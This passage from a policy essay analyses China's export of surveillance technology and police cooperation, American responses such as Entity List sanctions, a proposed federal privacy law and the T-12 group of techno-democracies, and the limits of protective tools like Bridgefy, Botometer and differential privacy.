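Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China’s Global Surveillance Exports*, found that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008. Her count excluded places that had only bought some cameras. Countries with high crime rates or strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt the platforms, but how democratic a country was made little difference. Local officials often wanted to reduce crime and attract investment. In the Philippines, the government agreed to a 12,000-camera system from Huawei and a Chinese partner that was meant to cut crime by 15%,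 while legislators worried about privacy and Chinese access to the data.

Carnegie's 2019 index gives the objection more support. It found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Of advanced democracies, 51% used it, compared with only 37% of closed autocracies. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, with Huawei in at least 50, but American companies supplied 32. Buyers also combine technology from several suppliers. Huawei was helping Saudi Arabia with safe cities, while Japan's NEC supplied facial recognition cameras and Britain's BAE supplied mass surveillance systems. In France, Marseille worked with ZTE on a network of nearly a thousand cameras, and Huawei gave Valenciennes a demonstration system.

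The index records only whether a country has the technology, so a democracy with one small project counts the same as China. The surveillance industry publication IPVM argued in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that the index was therefore badly wrong about the contrast between China's much heavier use and that of Western democracies. IPVM also found errors in the list of key companies, and Feldstein corrected some parts in response.

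The counts and the trade study can also both be right, because they measure different things. Many rich democracies have surveillance AI, which is unsurprising because they buy a lot of technology of every kind. The trade study compared China's surveillance exports with its other advanced exports, and found that only surveillance AI went disproportionately to weak democracies and autocracies.

Greitens herself later gave the best reply to the demand argument. In a working paper, she and Edward Goldring found that the strongest predictor of whether a country received Chinese surveillance technology was whether it had a strategic partnership with China, and how close that partnership was. Friendly countries trade more anyway, so this does not prove that Beijing directs the sales. But China's government can decide which of the countries that want the technology are able to buy it. A loan from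 a Chinese state bank covered about 94% of the cost of the Philippine project. Feldstein thought that Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan might not have obtained such technology without cheap Chinese loans.

Greitens expects China to sell tools of control where this helps keep the Chinese Communist Party secure, but she does not think it wants every customer to copy its political system. Some buyers want to protect their own hold on power, while others want less crime and find that China offers help faster and more cheaply than the United States. The essay's argument depends only on the first group being large, which does not require a Chinese master plan.

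How buyers use the equipment matters more than why China sold it. Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* examined Huawei's technology transfers worldwide by estimating what would have happened in each country without them. The effect depended on the country's existing political institutions. In a version of the paper limited to Africa, the transfers helped autocracies with digital surveillance, internet shutdowns and the repression of particular people. In African democracies, they may have slightly reduced human rights abuses, though that estimate is less reliable.

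The critics are right that local politics determines how governments use the technology, but this offers limited reassurance because autocracies received 81% of Huawei's transfers to Africa.

### Police cooperation and the 2025 leak

Recent evidence suggests that China increasingly combines equipment with training. Greitens reported that China's minister of public security promised in 2024 to train 3,000 foreign police officers over the following year. *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), from the Strauss Center at the University of Texas, introduced a report by Greitens, Rana Siu Inboden and Adam Klein that treats surveillance technology as one of several forms of control that China provides abroad. In June 2026 the center reported that China had signed at least 205 police and security cooperation agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006. In October it described Chinese-built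 police training facilities in Nepal, Costa Rica, Samoa and Uzbekistan. Costa Rica is a stable democracy, so an agreement or a training facility is not in itself a sign of repression.

In September 2025, leaked files from Geedge Networks exposed the export of internet controls. The Chinese company is connected with the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking and monitoring internet traffic. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* called the files the first verifiable technical evidence of how China develops that system, and said they also show how it exports censorship. A government that can buy the equipment ready-made avoids much of the expense that Fontaine and Rogers thought might keep others from copying China. The review attributes the exports to the Communist Party, but a company's technical files are better evidence of what it built than of who decided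 to sell the equipment abroad.

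## 2019 to 2026: the proposed American response and what was done

Fontaine and Frederick devoted one paragraph of their CNAS essay to what democracies should do. They wanted democracies to sanction people and groups that use the new tools for repression, impose heavier penalties on technology companies complicit in gross abuses, invest in countermeasures, and better protect their own systems against intruders. Democracies would also have to distinguish legitimate uses, such as ordinary police work, from uses that entrench a ruling party, curtail rights or meddle in other countries. Fontaine and Frederick did not specify who would make that distinction, or how.

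Frederick supplied much of the detail in 2020. In *The Razor's Edge*, her CNAS report of that September, she proposed a federal privacy law and a State Department scorecard to help American companies judge whether a foreign government would misuse their products. The warning signs included compulsory collection of data on a whole population, a record of supplying repressive governments, and a lack of independent courts that could block official demands for private data. Companies would still decide whether to sell. Three months later, in CNAS's *Democracy by Design*, she went further and asked the government to make its voluntary human rights checks on the end use of exports legally binding. A company that stands to lose a contract has a strong incentive to interpret a voluntary scorecard leniently.

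Frederick and nine co-authors then wrote CNAS's *The Future of the Digital Order* (2021), which extended the plan to friendly autocracies. They argued that the United States did not have "the luxury" of working only with democracies. They wanted explicit guidance for American companies in these markets, a ban on joint ventures with Chinese companies in fields such as smart cities, and a rule stopping former US government cybersecurity experts from working for foreign governments. The report also describes Middle Eastern governments, some of them American partners, using digital tools to spy on their citizens, which complicates the essay's picture of democracies against autocracies.

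### Sanctions and export controls

The United States has acted most on this part of the programme, mainly through the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send American technology to the foreign organisations on the list. Officials' default is to refuse most licences for the surveillance firms on it.

The Entity List now includes two Chinese surveillance suppliers that the essay named. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) added CloudWalk, the supplier of Zimbabwe's facial recognition system, and eight other organisations on 5 June 2020. The government added the camera maker Tiandy, which had clients in more than 60 countries when the essay came out, on 16 December 2022. Its stated reasons had little to do with the exports that worried Fontaine and Frederick. It listed CloudWalk for its part in the repression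 of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, and did not mention Zimbabwe. It cited Xinjiang again for Tiandy, and said the company had also helped Iran's Revolutionary Guard obtain American goods.

Tiandy's listing also shows how the government's priorities had shifted. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed 30 of the 36 organisations in its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) for supporting China's military modernisation, including 21 from a group it described as major developers and sellers of AI chips. It accused only Tiandy of helping with surveillance in Xinjiang.

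The Entity List restricts what a company can buy from the United States but does not stop it from selling cameras, even to Americans. Frederick noted that Amazon ordered 1,500 thermal cameras in April 2020 from Dahua, a Chinese company already on the list. Whether the list limits the spread of surveillance therefore depends on how badly the listed companies need American parts and expertise.

There was doubt from the start about whether export restrictions would work. When the American government restricted exports to a first group of Chinese AI companies in October 2019, including Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii, many of them said they had expected the move and prepared for it, Fortune (2019) reported. The restrictions also did not prevent the companies from selling to Chinese police departments, and their home market was large. Surveillance accounted for 53.8% of AI applications in China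 that year, according to figures in the South China Morning Post.

Later evidence suggests that listing hurts firms more than the sceptics expected. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared the accounts of listed and unlisted Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024, using differences in listing dates to separate the effect of listing from other trends. Listing cut revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. It had no significant effect on solvency, so the firms shrank but on average survived. The three economists work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They acknowledge that they could not systematically see whether listed firms set up new companies to get round the rules. If some did, part of the lost revenue may have moved to those companies.

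The effect on innovation is less clear. World Bank economists Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched 182 listed firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced the number and quality of their patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and firms that already held many patents were affected less. But Albertson and colleagues cite four other studies in which listing increased patenting, research spending or other measures of innovation. Both results are plausible, because losing American collaborators makes research harder but losing American components gives firms a stronger reason to do it.

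Neither the MITRE study nor the World Bank study looks at surveillance firms separately or measures whether listed firms sold fewer systems to foreign governments. The essay's proposal concerned those sales, so the claim that the Entity List slows digital authoritarianism is still mostly inferred from the damage to the firms.

From October 2022 the government went beyond individual companies and restricted China's access to advanced chips in general, and it added further controls in 2023 and 2024. In its 2021 report, CNAS had cautioned that general controls on AI chips might encourage China to make its own, and had asked the Commerce Department to weigh them against narrower controls on particular users and uses. Chinese developers adapted to the restrictions. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models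 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier American rules.

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips in data centres outside China. In November 2026 the US government extended its licensing rules to such remote access. It is too early to know how well this works. The aim is to slow the development of powerful AI models, and the change will do little to limit facial recognition, which needs so little computing power that a phone can run it. It could do more to limit the language models used to sort posts and compile dossiers, though a ministry can keep using any model it has already downloaded.

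### A federal privacy law

Frederick proposed an American privacy law because, she argued, democracies cannot persuade undecided countries to reject the Chinese approach to surveillance without offering a better one. She was thinking mainly of what she called swing states, such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, which mix democratic and illiberal practice. Her law would set strict limits on how long federal agencies keep personal data, treat biometric records as especially sensitive, and limit the ability of different systems to exchange them. Frederick had found that incompatible databases were among the main obstacles to China's own surveillance, and she wanted Congress to deliberately create a similar obstacle for American agencies.

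Congress came fairly close to passing a federal privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it, partly because Californian politicians objected that it would override their state's stronger law. A successor bill in 2024 did not get out of committee. Both bills dealt mainly with companies, while Frederick's proposal also covered the government's use of personal data. Her argument from example is hard to test without a law, but it also implies that American diplomats who recommend privacy rules to India are less persuasive because they have had no comprehensive federal law of their own to point to.

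### The T-12

Fontaine's most ambitious proposal was a new international group, which he put forward with Jared Cohen, who ran Jigsaw at the time, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies. In *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), they argued that democracies were responding to China one at a time. Washington had banned Huawei from its 5G networks and threatened to withhold intelligence from allies that did not do the same, yet many allies refused because they had no cheap alternative.

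They wanted 12 "techno-democracies", meaning democracies with leading technology sectors, to meet regularly as the T-12:

- the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland and Sweden
- Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and Israel

Cohen and Fontaine modelled the T-12 on the G7, which began in 1973 as an informal talk among four finance ministers in the White House library. The T-12 would have no large secretariat and no defence treaty. Members would first share information, for example about insecure supply chains, and agree on standards for new technologies. Cohen and Fontaine chose facial recognition as a test case. The group might accept its use to secure large events or investigate crimes but reject its use for social control, the same distinction the essay had made. Later the members might align their export controls on surveillance tools and lend poorer countries money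 to buy equipment from trusted suppliers.

Cohen and Fontaine expected people to object that the world already has enough international groups. They replied that no existing group was suitable. The G7 left out important technology powers, the G20 included China and Russia, and NATO was a military alliance. Cohen and Fontaine thought China and Russia would probably see the T-12 as a threat, but that failing to cooperate would do more harm than any retaliation. They also conceded that democracies disagree about a great deal, and took this as a reason to try a new forum.

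That last answer is incomplete, because some of the disagreements concern surveillance itself. Cohen and Fontaine noted that Israel's NSO Group sells phone spyware to autocracies, and expected Europeans to object to these sales within the proposed group. India would be a founding member, although Frederick had just classed it as a swing state and criticised its internet shutdowns and its plans for a centralised facial recognition system. If the group needs India's agreement, it might set fairly weak rules on facial recognition, but without India it would lose the member most able to influence other swing states.

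Webster and Sherman, in *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* (2021), rejected the idea of rival technology blocs. They argued that separate networks would require duplicating very complex supply chains at enormous cost, and that cyberattacks would still cross the divide. Countries that depend less on each other also have less reason to refrain from attacking each other's power grids. They accepted some restrictions, favouring close scrutiny of a few sensitive fields and openness in the rest, and they wanted American officials to examine surveillance technology from democracies as well as from autocracies.

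Some of this does not apply to Cohen and Fontaine, who did not propose separate internets and were willing to work with China on AI safety. But they did want to move chip production out of China. The point about interdependence also applies to the Entity List, which works because Chinese firms rely on American technology. Each use of the list gives those firms a reason to rely less on that technology. The World Bank study found that firms with more patents of their own suffered less, which suggests that relying less on American technology would protect them.

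The T-12 has not been formed. Cohen and Fontaine were still calling for it in September 2021 in Le Grand Continent's *Unite technodemocracies*, although by then the G7 had issued a statement on AI and technical standards, and the United States and the European Union had set up a Trade and Technology Council. Governments took up parts of the agenda in other ways. In December 2021 the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced a joint initiative on export controls and human rights, which produced a code of conduct in 2023. The code is voluntary, so it falls short of the binding checks Frederick had asked for.

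### Protective technology

In May 2021, Frederick and Fontaine (2021) returned to countermeasures in *Democracy’s Digital Defenses*, which collected tools that could help people resist surveillance and propaganda. Companies had developed many of these tools to protect their customers' privacy. Frederick and Fontaine were more hopeful than in 2019. Protesters in Hong Kong had used a crowdsourced map to avoid the police and had recruited on the dating app Tinder.

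Two of their recommendations had already done badly in tests. One was Bridgefy, an app that passes messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth, so protesters can use it when the government cuts off the internet. In August 2020, nine months before Frederick and Fontaine recommended it, cryptographers at Royal Holloway, University of London, showed that an attacker could read Bridgefy's messages, impersonate users, map who was talking to whom and shut down the whole network with one malicious message. The company responded by adopting the Signal app's well-regarded encryption, but a second analysis in 2022 found that an attacker could still read private messages and track users. An insecure app can be worse than none, because people may write things in it that they would otherwise say only in person.

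Botometer, from Indiana University, estimated whether a Twitter account was a bot. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested it in 2020 on 4,134 accounts that they already knew to be human or automated. The scores were imprecise, especially for accounts in German, and changed over time, so the tool mislabelled many people and many bots. It was trained on older and simpler bots than those that language models now run.

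Differential privacy has a much firmer basis because it is a mathematical guarantee that the answers a system releases will be nearly the same whatever any one person's data contain. The simplest way to provide it is randomised response. Suppose an app asks its users whether they attended a banned rally. Each user's phone secretly tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the phone gives the true answer. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

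- Someone who attended answers "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.
- Someone who did not attend answers "yes" with probability 1/4.

A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from someone who went as from someone who didn't. Differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε for any answer and any two possible facts about a person, where ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy is lost. Here e^ε = 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

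The noise cancels out over a large group. If a share p of users attended, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. So if 3,000 of 10,000 users answer "yes", the best estimate is that 10% attended, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The answers can therefore be used to estimate attendance without showing for certain who was there.

This protects people less well against a police state than Frederick and Fontaine implied. If 10% of users attended, a user who answers "yes" has a 25% chance of having been there. That would be useless as evidence in a fair court, but it would give a government willing to detain innocent people a list on which one name in four is right, compared with less than 1% for the street cameras in the earlier example. Repeated questions also weaken the protection. After ten answers with fresh coin tosses, the ratio can reach 3 to the power of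 10, or about 59,000. The method also reveals facts about groups by design, so a government could still identify the most rebellious district and punish everyone in it.

Privacy also depends on who adds the noise. With randomised response, the true answer never leaves the phone. For its reports on movement during the Covid-19 pandemic, which Frederick and Fontaine gave as an example, Google held the real locations and added noise before publishing the totals. Readers of the reports could not follow one person, but a government with the legal power to demand the original data could.

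Neither version would work on street cameras. The police own the camera and the database, and they want to identify a particular person, so they have no reason to add noise that would spoil the match. Another of the essay's suggestions, keeping personal data on people's own devices, has the same problem. Frederick and Fontaine thought this could in theory thwart China's social credit system, but that system uses records that courts and banks already hold.

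Tools of this kind also need outside funding, since dissidents can pay little for them. In *Democracy by Design*, Frederick asked Congress to fund research on them partly through "a restored Open Technology Fund". The fund uses American government money to support encryption and anti-censorship software, and a new head of its parent agency had disrupted its work in 2020. In March 2025 the agency terminated the fund's grant, and the fund sued to recover the money. Even if the fund wins, dissidents in Iran or China have to consider that software they depend on may lose its funding because of a political dispute in Washington.

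### The authors since 2021, and surveillance in the United States

By June 2021 Frederick had left CNAS and was director of the Tech Policy Center at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Fontaine remained at CNAS. In 2025 he also became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the AI company's board. His role in overseeing Anthropic is relevant because the company's account of governments using Claude for surveillance is some of the best support for the essay he and Frederick published in 2019. The account is embarrassing to Anthropic, though, which makes it more believable than a favorable report about its product would be.

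In 2020, Frederick argued that American surveillance differed from Chinese surveillance because courts, journalists and voters in a democracy could contest it. San Francisco, Oakland and several other cities had already banned their own officials from using facial recognition. She did not claim that the United States had less surveillance. It had one camera for every 4.6 people, compared with one for every 4.1 in China, and the FBI had searched driving licence and visa photographs for suspects for more than a decade. Google's location records, which covered at least hundreds of millions of devices, were open to searches for every phone that had been near a given place.

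Later events in Baltimore, one of Frederick's examples, supported her argument. The city had announced that three aircraft would film about 90% of it so that detectives could trace people's movements to and from a crime. Residents sued, and the city ended the programme in early 2021. That June, a federal appeals court ruled that using the programme's records without a warrant violated the constitution.

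Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was starting to use AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The government presented this as a security measure, and Hamas is a banned terrorist organisation in the United States, but software that scans posts for signs of unacceptable political sympathies is close to the tool Fontaine and Frederick warned about in 2019. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech.

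The ruling concerned the deportations, not the software, and it came months after the first arrests. It is still the kind of check Frederick had in mind, and Uyghurs in Xinjiang have nothing like it. But such a check requires someone to find out about the surveillance and be able to sue, which is easier when aircraft circle over a city than when software reads social media posts.
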